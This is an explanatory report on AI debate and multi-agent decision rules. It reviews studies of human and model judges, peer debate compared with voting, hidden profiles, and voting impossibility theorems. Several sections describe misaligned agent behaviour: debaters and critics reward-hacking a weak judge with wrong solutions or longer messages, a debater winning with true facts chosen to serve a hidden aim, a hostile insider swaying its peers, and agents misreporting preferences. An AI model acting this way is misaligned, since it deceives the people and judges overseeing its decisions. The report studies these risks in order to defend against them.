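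*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same with language models as debaters. People judging those debates were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

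Some of the benefit of debate may come just from reading two cases. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested a version with two advisers who didn't see each other's arguments. Judges were right roughly 77% of the time, about as often as after a debate. Either the debaters' replies to each other were poor, or the judge couldn't use them.

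### People who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two GPT-4o debaters, or one GPT-4o adviser, argued from reference documents for three rounds, and the judges could question them. The figures show the percentage of correct judgments before and after, from 448 sessions of each kind:

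| Judges | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream views, but for the sceptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

When the lone adviser disagreed with a judge's initial answer, it changed the judge's mind in three-quarters of the sessions where the judge had been wrong and about half of those where the judge had been right. A second debater provides some protection against being persuaded of a wrong answer. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser.

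For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair was about whether a European fusion reactor released a record 59 megajoules or never sustained a reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

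The study included 507 people in five experiments, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged the same pair of statements before and after reading one debate. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), with 19 people switching to it and four switching away. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

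This is decent evidence that debate helps people, though it is weaker than the headline result suggests. The debate group started below 50%, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean. On final scores alone, debate leads consultancy by nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. People who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than chance. The benefit may also be limited to the matters debated. When Carro and colleagues asked 89 other people about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% were right, which is not clearly better than guessing.

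### Model judges start higher and gain less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows how often some of them were right, with the people from the debate group for comparison:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
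| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Even Claude Sonnet 4, after losing six points, was right far more often than the human judges. For accurate verdicts on these questions, a principal would do best to ask one of the large commercial models, with or without a debate.

But these models had probably seen the facts during training, which would not be true of a fact such as whether a particular timber supplier paid its bills last month. To get round this, Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it for good reasons, so the scores may partly reflect which instruction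 each model gave more weight to.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with assigned beliefs. GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants, with their demographics and their views on COVID-19, were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the participants themselves. The debaters knew the judge's persona, but hiding it from them made little difference. It is hard to see why imitating a particular person would make a model better at judging claims about COVID-19, and the judges with assigned beliefs in the Buenos Aires study did no better than people. A persona is therefore a doubtful way to improve a judge. The reference documents are a more plausible reason for debate's success in the COVID-19 study, because they gave the debaters information that even a knowledgeable judge might lack.

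### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when a weaker model gains from a debate. In their design, one copy of a strong model solves a programming or logic problem. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After any rebuttals, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. All three can see the whole problem.

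They later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 score, multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task and judge | Solution only | One adviser | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
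| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

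Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. In mathematics, though, every judge did worse with consultancy, where an adviser defends the solution, than when it saw only the solution. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, debate beat consultancy by six points but still didn't beat showing the judge only the solution. Debate was clearly better than that baseline in only four pairings. It therefore helps to check how the judge would have done alone before accepting a claim that debate works.

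In the logic and code pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. A single criticism worked about as well as a full debate in these pairings, and it takes much less computation.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. In their review of correct verdicts, judges that benefited from debate did their own checking at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. With gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as if the criticism had replaced the judge's own checking. But its critic was also no better than the judge, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

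A judge that appears to check the critic may just be following it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Qwen3.5-35B caught 88% of the relevant cases when its critic was right and 47% when its critic was wrong. Hard problems may have misled both models, but Elasky and colleagues suspect "rubber stamping". In the paper's successful pairings, the judge ended within three points of the critic's own score, so a principal could have had almost the same accuracy by letting the critic decide.

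The reason not to do so is that a critic may be dishonest, and this experiment had no dishonest critics. Michael objected, in a comment on the results, that a critic free to agree is more like a grading assistant than a debate opponent. He also suspected that macro-F1 overstated debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still significant gains over consultancy. The gains were about 11 points in logic and, for Qwen3.5-35B, 7.6 in code and 2.5 in mathematics.

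The two conditions explain part of the Buenos Aires result. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew much more than the human judges about fusion reactors, while most of the commercial models already knew the answers and had little to gain. The conditions explain Gemma 3 4B's result less well, because it had plenty to learn but lost 25 points. It may have failed to check what it read, like the weaker judges in Elasky's experiments.

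The designs also differ in what the judge can learn from an objection. Elasky's critic objected only if it thought the solution was wrong, so the objection itself was evidence. Carro and colleagues assigned a debater to each statement, so one of them always objected and the judge could use only the content of the arguments. The judge can check arguments about a program more easily than arguments about a reactor's output, because it can work through a test case. A critic that is allowed to agree is therefore useful if it is honest, but if it has its own reasons to block an action, the judge can learn little from its objection alone.

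### Debaters trained against the judge

A judge that performs well at first may do worse once the debaters have had thousands of chances to learn its weaknesses. Exploiting those weaknesses is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through errors in the scoring instead of by doing the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The only judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout.

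Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only two points higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%), but it lasted, which matters because a company without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

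The exploitation began sooner when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, but they could compensate by letting the solver reply to the critic. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including in training even if they change few verdicts afterwards.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its messages grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit its judge.

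### Winning with true arguments that serve another aim

A debater who argues for the correct verdict may still have had another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can show that it is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

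In the timber case, suppose several true facts would each persuade the manager to keep the old contract, such as the cheaper supplier's late shipments or a complaint about the haulier that supplier uses. An agent that also wants the company to stop using that haulier can win by citing the complaint. Its opponent has no reason to point this out, since doing so wouldn't change who wins. Rewarding accuracy doesn't prevent it either, because the fact is true and the verdict is right.

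The choice of judge affects how far such influence spreads. A manager will remember the complaint when the haulier's contract comes up for renewal. A model judge can start the next debate with no memory of this one if the system stores only the verdict. But the company then has no record of the reasons, which it may need if the decision goes wrong. It could instead keep the record and require a separate debate before anyone uses it for another decision. These precautions follow from the argument but have not yet been shown to work in practice.

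Selected facts can also influence the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) builds debates from detective stories. Each debater first presents preselected facts that favour its side, without interpreting them, then accuses a suspect and answers the other side. Because each story has a known solution, the experimenters can see whether changing how one side argues moves the judge towards it. A principal could test a judge in the same way, using past decisions whose results are known.

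### Fast or numerous decisions

The judges in the COVID-19 study needed about 11 minutes per claim. At that rate, a company with a thousand decisions a day would need about 183 hours of judging every day. Human judges are therefore practical only for decisions that are rare or important enough to justify the time.

Several people judge better than one if they vote separately. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with one another before answering again raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

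Adding copies of a model is less useful, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the improvement could be due to the mix of models or the personas. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed design for agents whose decisions others can audit, gives little weight to agreement without new, checked evidence, even between models from different companies, because their training data overlaps too much.

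For fast or numerous decisions, that leaves a model as the first judge, with people reviewing some of its verdicts. Suppose ten of a thousand daily orders are bad, and the model stops eight of them along with a tenth of the good ones. A person then has 107 orders to review, only eight of them bad. At 11 minutes each, the reviews take almost 20 hours. The other two bad orders go through unless someone also samples the approved ones. So when most proposals are sound, the human time needed depends largely on how many of them the judge stops by mistake.

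The principal can reduce the load by debating fewer decisions. *TRACE* would run a debate only when a warning flag, the stakes and the budget together justify it, and would treat the verdict as a proposal that must still pass a further check. The principal might also send people only the cases in which the judge is unsure, an approach with some support when the judge is human. In the Buenos Aires study, judges were right in 61.3% of all judgments after a debate, and in 74.0% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75. A model's stated confidence may be a worse guide, since Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident on average even in groups where it became more accurate.

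Carro and colleagues' one experiment with mixed panels provides little evidence about this division of labour. Each person discussed the debate with two models, but the experimenters had assigned the models opposite sides to defend. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. If an action can't wait for a person, as when a robot is already moving, the model judge has to decide alone, and the default action should be one that is safe to take by mistake.

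### From factual questions to actions

Every experiment described here used questions with a correct answer. Elasky's results are the most relevant to approving actions, because the judge had to accept or reject a proposal. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A judge of actions would also need to reject bad proposals without rejecting more good ones. But the merits of a timber contract depend partly on forecasts that the judge can't check yet and partly on what the company wants.

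Michael argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate's success on factual questions doesn't carry over to questions about what a principal wants. A judge who is not the principal sees only the instructions, which may leave out something important. Principals also have different values, and a debater that doesn't know its principal's values can't tell which arguments are relevant. Letting the principal judge solves only part of the problem, since people are often mistaken about what they want, and an agent that helps them think it over may also manipulate them. Michael proposes experiments in which a principal revises the instructions with an agent's help and later says whether they improved, but he acknowledges that a manipulated principal might also say they had.

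The evidence therefore supports letting a judge settle the factual parts of a decision. A model judge could decide whether the cheaper supplier's late shipments were all due to the port strike, and a person could check a sample of its verdicts. The furniture maker should decide how much saving would justify a late delivery, preferably before the debate begins, so that neither agent can influence the answer.

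## Debate among peers who settle the matter by consensus or vote

In a peer debate, the agents that argue also decide. This arrangement suits factual questions that all the agents want to get right, such as whether a timber supplier delivers on time. But even agents with no reason to lie can persuade one another to abandon a correct answer.

### The procedure

Most peer debates between language models follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

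1. Each agent receives the same question and answers it alone, giving reasons.
2. The system shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasons, or summaries of them if they are too long.
3. Each agent answers again, taking into account what it has read and its own earlier answer.
4. The agents repeat the sharing and revising for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
5. The system counts the final answers, and the most common one wins.

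Under a consensus rule, the agents keep debating until enough of them support the same answer. The threshold may be a majority, two-thirds or all of them. If they reach the round limit first, the default action applies.

The system could take a vote on the agents' first answers, before they debate. To test whether debate helps, an experimenter therefore has to compare the final vote with that earlier one. A comparison with a single agent can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of having more agents.

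### Debate compared with a plain vote

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat both a single agent and a plain majority vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, suspect that part of this gain came from the way a program read the agents' answers. The program had to find each final answer in a longer text, and it sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. Choi and his colleagues repeated the comparison on school maths problems, using a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, and told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format:

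| | Earlier way of reading answers | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3% | 88.7% |
| Vote without debate | 67.0% | 94.0% |

Debate leads the vote by eight points in one column and trails it by five in the other.

Choi and colleagues then compared the methods on seven sets of questions, using groups of five copies of the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%.

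Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate only 76%. Without arithmetic and school maths, debate is slightly ahead for Qwen (70.3% to 69.1%) but still behind for Llama (64.7% to 66.1%). The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it generally does harm. The differences were also small for more capable models. Three GPT-4 agents that debated for one or two rounds scored within a point of the plain vote on all four tasks Choi and colleagues tried.

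Debate also uses many more tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) than voting. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Group Perspective Matters*, using copies of Qwen3-8B with different personas. On four sets of maths problems, both were about 65% accurate, but debate used 33,500 tokens per problem and voting used 4,500. On four sets of other questions, debate used eight times as many tokens as voting and was less accurate (65.5% compared with 68.2%).

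### Why talking may add nothing

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that works like drawing tickets from a bag. Suppose three agents must choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a bag with three tickets for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It draws a ticket at random, gives that answer and puts the ticket back. Each agent then hears all three answers, including its own, and adds a matching ticket to its bag for each one.

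| Right answers among the three | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average new belief is 0.216 × 75 + 0.432 × 62.5 + 0.288 × 50 + 0.064 × 37.5 = 60%, the same as before the round, although the agents may become more or less sure of the right answer in a particular debate.

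The same holds for other numbers. If an agent has n tickets and a belief of p, and hears m answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is (np + mp)/(n + m) = p. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

A majority vote on the three agents' first answers, by contrast, does improve on a single agent, and is right 64.8% of the time. If the agents vote again after the round of talking, this drops slightly, to 64.2%. The drop occurs because an unlucky round leaves all three agents leaning towards the wrong answer together, so they are less able to correct one another's errors. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, since it applies only to the agents' individual beliefs. A vote among five agents that never talk would be right 68.3% of the time, and it needs only five answers, while the debate needs six.

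Voting helps only if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other answer. If each agent were right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a vote among three would be right only 35.2% of the time.

### When the result doesn't hold

The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons. Suppose instead that right answers come with better arguments, so that each right answer adds two tickets to every bag and each wrong one adds one. The average belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 66.3% in a single round. If the wrong answer is more persuasive, the average falls to 53.5%. Whether talking helps therefore depends on whether the agents can recognise a good argument.

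To see how much accuracy could improve, Choi and colleagues made every agent keep a right answer once it had found one. After five rounds on formal logic questions, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. The researchers also tried two methods that don't need the answers. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the last majority. In the other, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, about the same as a vote without debate.

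The model also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Suppose one agent starts with 90% belief in the right answer and two start with 60%, and all have five tickets' worth of prior belief. After one round of debate, the strong agent's belief drops to 82.5% on average and the others' rise to 63.8%. The group average stays at 70%, so the weaker agents together gain only what the strong one loses. A vote on the first answers would be right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong agent alone. A principal who knows which agent is best may therefore do better to let that agent decide.

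The experiments only partly match the model. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, and on most tasks it was. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, the published series starts at 54.0%, although a Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time. Much of that drop in accuracy seems to have happened before the flat part of the series begins.

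### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, examined groups of three agents running on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Mistral was the weakest of the three models. The groups debated for two rounds, and each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate for six of the ten groups:

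| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
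| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost about seven or eight points on every task. The group with one agent of each kind gained more than five points on general knowledge but reached only 63.4%, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o mini alone.

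Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that, among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents agreed with it. Some agents that had kept a right answer in the first round gave it up in the second.

It is sometimes sensible for an agent to give way to a majority. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are two possible answers. An agent that disagrees with the other two has only a 40% chance of being right, so it should switch. This reasoning fails if the other two make the same mistakes, as copies of a model often do, or if one of them copied the other. By the second round, an agent can't tell from the answers alone how many of its peers reached theirs independently.

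Wynn and colleagues tried to make the agents less likely to change their answers by telling them that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents didn't give up significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they gave up more. Zaman and colleagues also found that telling a model what it is graded on had little effect.

Wu, Song and colleagues had more success by controlling what each agent reads. After each round, a small trained program compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning, chooses which peers' answers each agent will see next, and adjusts the randomness of that agent's next answer. The program doesn't rely on the agents' stated confidence, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

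In groups of Qwen3-8B copies, this method was right 72.3% of the time on maths and 73.7% on other questions, 7.1 and 5.5 points better than a plain vote. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as the vote. Choosing which peers to read contributed more to the gain than adjusting the randomness. Unlike a plain vote, the program had to learn from questions with known answers. The main results measure accuracy rather than how often agents gave way, so they are only indirect evidence of less conformity.

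A group whose members are easily persuaded is also vulnerable to a member with a hostile aim. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one such insider cut the accuracy of the other three agents from 68.9% to 25.4%. After training to resist such persuasion, the three agents were right 68.8% of the time under the same attack.

### Puzzles on which talking helped

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found a large benefit from debate on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has several characters, who may be knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from what the characters say. In the standard set-up, three agents running on different models each assigned all the roles alone. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise that character's role after each discussion.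 Finally, they voted on each role separately.

With four characters, the group's vote got every role right in 17.3% of puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

Part of this gain comes from a weak starting point. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the group solved by voting. One likely reason is that voting on each role separately can produce a combination that no agent proposed. GPT-5, a stronger model than any in the group, also broke ties in the final vote. But the average agent's score also rose, to 77.1% after the debate, which neither the voting method nor the tie-breaker can explain.

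Agents can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle against the characters' statements, so a right answer is probably easier to defend than a wrong one. That would violate the assumption behind the martingale result. Some of the improvement may also come from going through the puzzle again, one character at a time, which a single agent could do alone.

Even here, most agents that began a round in a wrong majority rarely switched to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended such rounds with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6% of cases. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it improved final accuracy more than any other change of position.

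Groups that started without a clear majority ended up more accurate than others, after controlling for the quality of their first answers. Early disagreement can therefore help, perhaps because it gives the agents something to examine before they settle on an answer.

### Facts that only one agent has

In all the experiments so far, every agent received the same question and the same information. Talking has an obvious advantage over voting when the agents know different things.

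Suppose that three agents are voting on whether to switch timber suppliers, and that five facts of equal weight bear on the decision. All three agents know that the new supplier is cheaper and that its oak is better. Each agent also knows one fact against the switch that the others don't. The delivery agent knows about the late shipments, the finance agent knows that the supplier is behind on its debts, and the workshop agent knows that the new planks don't fit the saw. Each agent sees two facts in favour and one against, so all three vote to switch, even though three of the five facts are against it.

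Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A vote on the first answers is unanimous and wrong, and adding agents with the same partial view only makes the result look more reliable. Sharing answers without reasons doesn't help, because each agent learns only that the others agree with it. A system like MADRA, which stops as soon as the agents agree, could end the debate before any agent mentioned the debts or the saw.

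In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best candidate for student body president. When the facts in the best candidate's favour were scattered among the members, most groups chose someone else. Later studies found that groups spend much of their discussion on facts that everyone already knows. In 2025, Li, Naito and Shirado gave similar tasks to language models. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts did worse than a single agent that had all of them.

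A designer who gives each agent different records creates the conditions for a hidden profile. If all the records fit into one agent's input, it is simplest to give that agent all of them. Otherwise, the designer can ask each agent to list its evidence before it recommends anything, and show the combined list to the whole group. The order matters because an agent that has already recommended the switch may leave out the one fact that counts against it.

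### Voting or consensus

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama 3 8B, discussed each question. The consensus rules required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree. Under the voting rules, each agent could cast one vote, rank the answers, divide 25 points among them, or approve as many as it liked. The table shows average scores for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting:

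| Questions | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist knowledge (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for questions of knowledge and voting for questions of reasoning. They suggest that consensus makes the agents check each fact repeatedly, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The evidence for this recommendation is uneven. Consensus led by 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro, more than the typical variation between runs, but its leads on the other two knowledge tests were within that variation. Voting did much better on two of the three reasoning tasks.

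The two families also differed in how long the agents talked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. Agents under a voting rule had to discuss the question for three rounds before they could vote, and averaged 3.38 rounds. Agents under a consensus rule could stop as soon as they agreed. They averaged 1.42 rounds and often just polished the first agent's answer.

Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve every answer, which left 59% of the discussions without a decision. Under this rule, the default action would take effect more often than anything the agents had proposed.

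Some of the reading questions had no answer in the text, and the right response was to say so. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and stricter consensus rules did better than looser ones. This modestly supports requiring unanimity for actions that should go ahead only on firm evidence. But unanimity also lets any agent block a decision, which gives agents with different goals a reason to misreport.

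All these rules need answers that a program can compare. Two agents may propose timber contracts that differ only in wording, or contracts that look alike but set different penalties for delay. The designer can avoid this problem by fixing a short list of options before the vote, though the list may leave out the best contract.

### Setting up a peer debate

Kaesberg and colleagues tested whether agents should record an answer before they see anyone else's. In their ordinary debates, one agent drafted an answer and the others responded to it. Making every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which agents could see one another's solutions from the previous round but could not otherwise communicate, raised it by 7.4 points. Both gains come from one set of questions and a small model, and neither test involved facts that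 only one agent knew. With a hidden profile, restricting communication could do harm if the solutions leave out the decisive evidence.

Instructions about how to argue worked less well. Telling agents to be critical did not reliably improve results. Letting them share their reasoning but not their conclusions lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made their final answers more alike.

The case for limiting the number of rounds is reasonably good. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the discussion before the vote from one round to ten, longer discussions led to slightly lower accuracy overall, although accuracy jumped at ten rounds for unexplained reasons. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. On the logic puzzles, going through all the characters a second time made no clear difference. A designer could start with one or two rounds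 and allow more only if tests on past decisions show that they help.

Increasing the number of agents from one to ten slightly raised accuracy on StrategyQA. Larger groups also did better on the logic puzzles, but Wu, Li and Li enlarged their groups by adding the strongest agent, so its ability may explain the improvement.

The evidence on using different models is mixed. On the logic puzzles, a varied group of strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, although the models also differed in ability. Wynn and colleagues found that adding a weak model often made a group worse. It makes sense to test each model alone and combine only those that perform about equally well. Giving one model different personas is a poor substitute for using different models if it makes the same mistakes in every role.

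None of these experiments tested whether recording dissent improves decisions. Such a record would contain each agent's first and final answers, its reason for any change and any remaining objection. The principal could then tell whether the agents agreed from the start or the delivery agent gave way after two rounds.

How the principal uses the record may matter as much as keeping it. Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a finished decision. On StrategyQA, agents that could read the earlier discussion challenged the decision 60% less often than those that saw only the answer. The challenges didn't improve accuracy in either case, so a final review by another agent doesn't guarantee a better decision. But a reviewer who forms an opinion from the evidence before reading the debate is less likely to just follow the group.

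With the first answers, the principal can also count the votes both before and after the discussion, with little extra work. If the two counts differ, the principal can look for the argument or fact that changed the result. In the timber case, a newly disclosed debt would justify the change, but if the only reason given were "the other two agents disagree", the principal would have reason to investigate before signing.

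## Turning conflicting goals into one decision

Suppose the agents agree on every factual question about the timber contract. They all expect the new supplier to save nine per cent and to deliver late about three times a year. The finance agent still favours switching because it gives most weight to money, while the delivery agent favours the old supplier because it gives most weight to punctuality. More evidence won't resolve this disagreement, so the principal needs a rule that turns the agents' preferences into one action.

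### Two impossibility theorems

Suppose there is a third option, which is to split the order between the two suppliers. The agents rank the options like this:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Switch | Split | Keep |
| Workshop | Split | Keep | Switch |
| Delivery | Keep | Switch | Split |

The delivery agent puts splitting last because it would have to coordinate two suppliers. Two of the three agents prefer switching to splitting, two prefer splitting to keeping, and two prefer keeping to switching. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the agents first vote between keeping and switching, keeping wins and then loses to splitting. If they first vote between switching and splitting, switching wins and then loses to keeping.

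Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and never produces a circle.
- If every agent prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
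- No agent is a dictator, whose preferences always become the collective ranking.

No rule meets all four.

The difficulty remains even if the principal needs only a decision and not a full ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied rules that pick one option without using chance and under which at least three options can win. They showed that if the agents may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships.

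The theorem applies to debate even though the agents exchange reasons as well as votes, because Gibbard's proof covers any procedure in which the agents' behaviour determines the outcome. In a debate, each agent chooses what to argue, and the arguments and the decision rule together produce an action. Unless one agent always gets its way, honest argument can't be the best strategy for every agent in every situation. The debate may change the agents' preferences, but some rule still has to turn their final preferences into a choice. The theorem doesn't establish how often an agent could gain by misreporting or whether it would notice the opportunity.

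### Adding up scores

Agents can express more with scores than with rankings, because a score shows how much better one option is than another. Suppose A and B rate three options from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. Their true values are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 10 |

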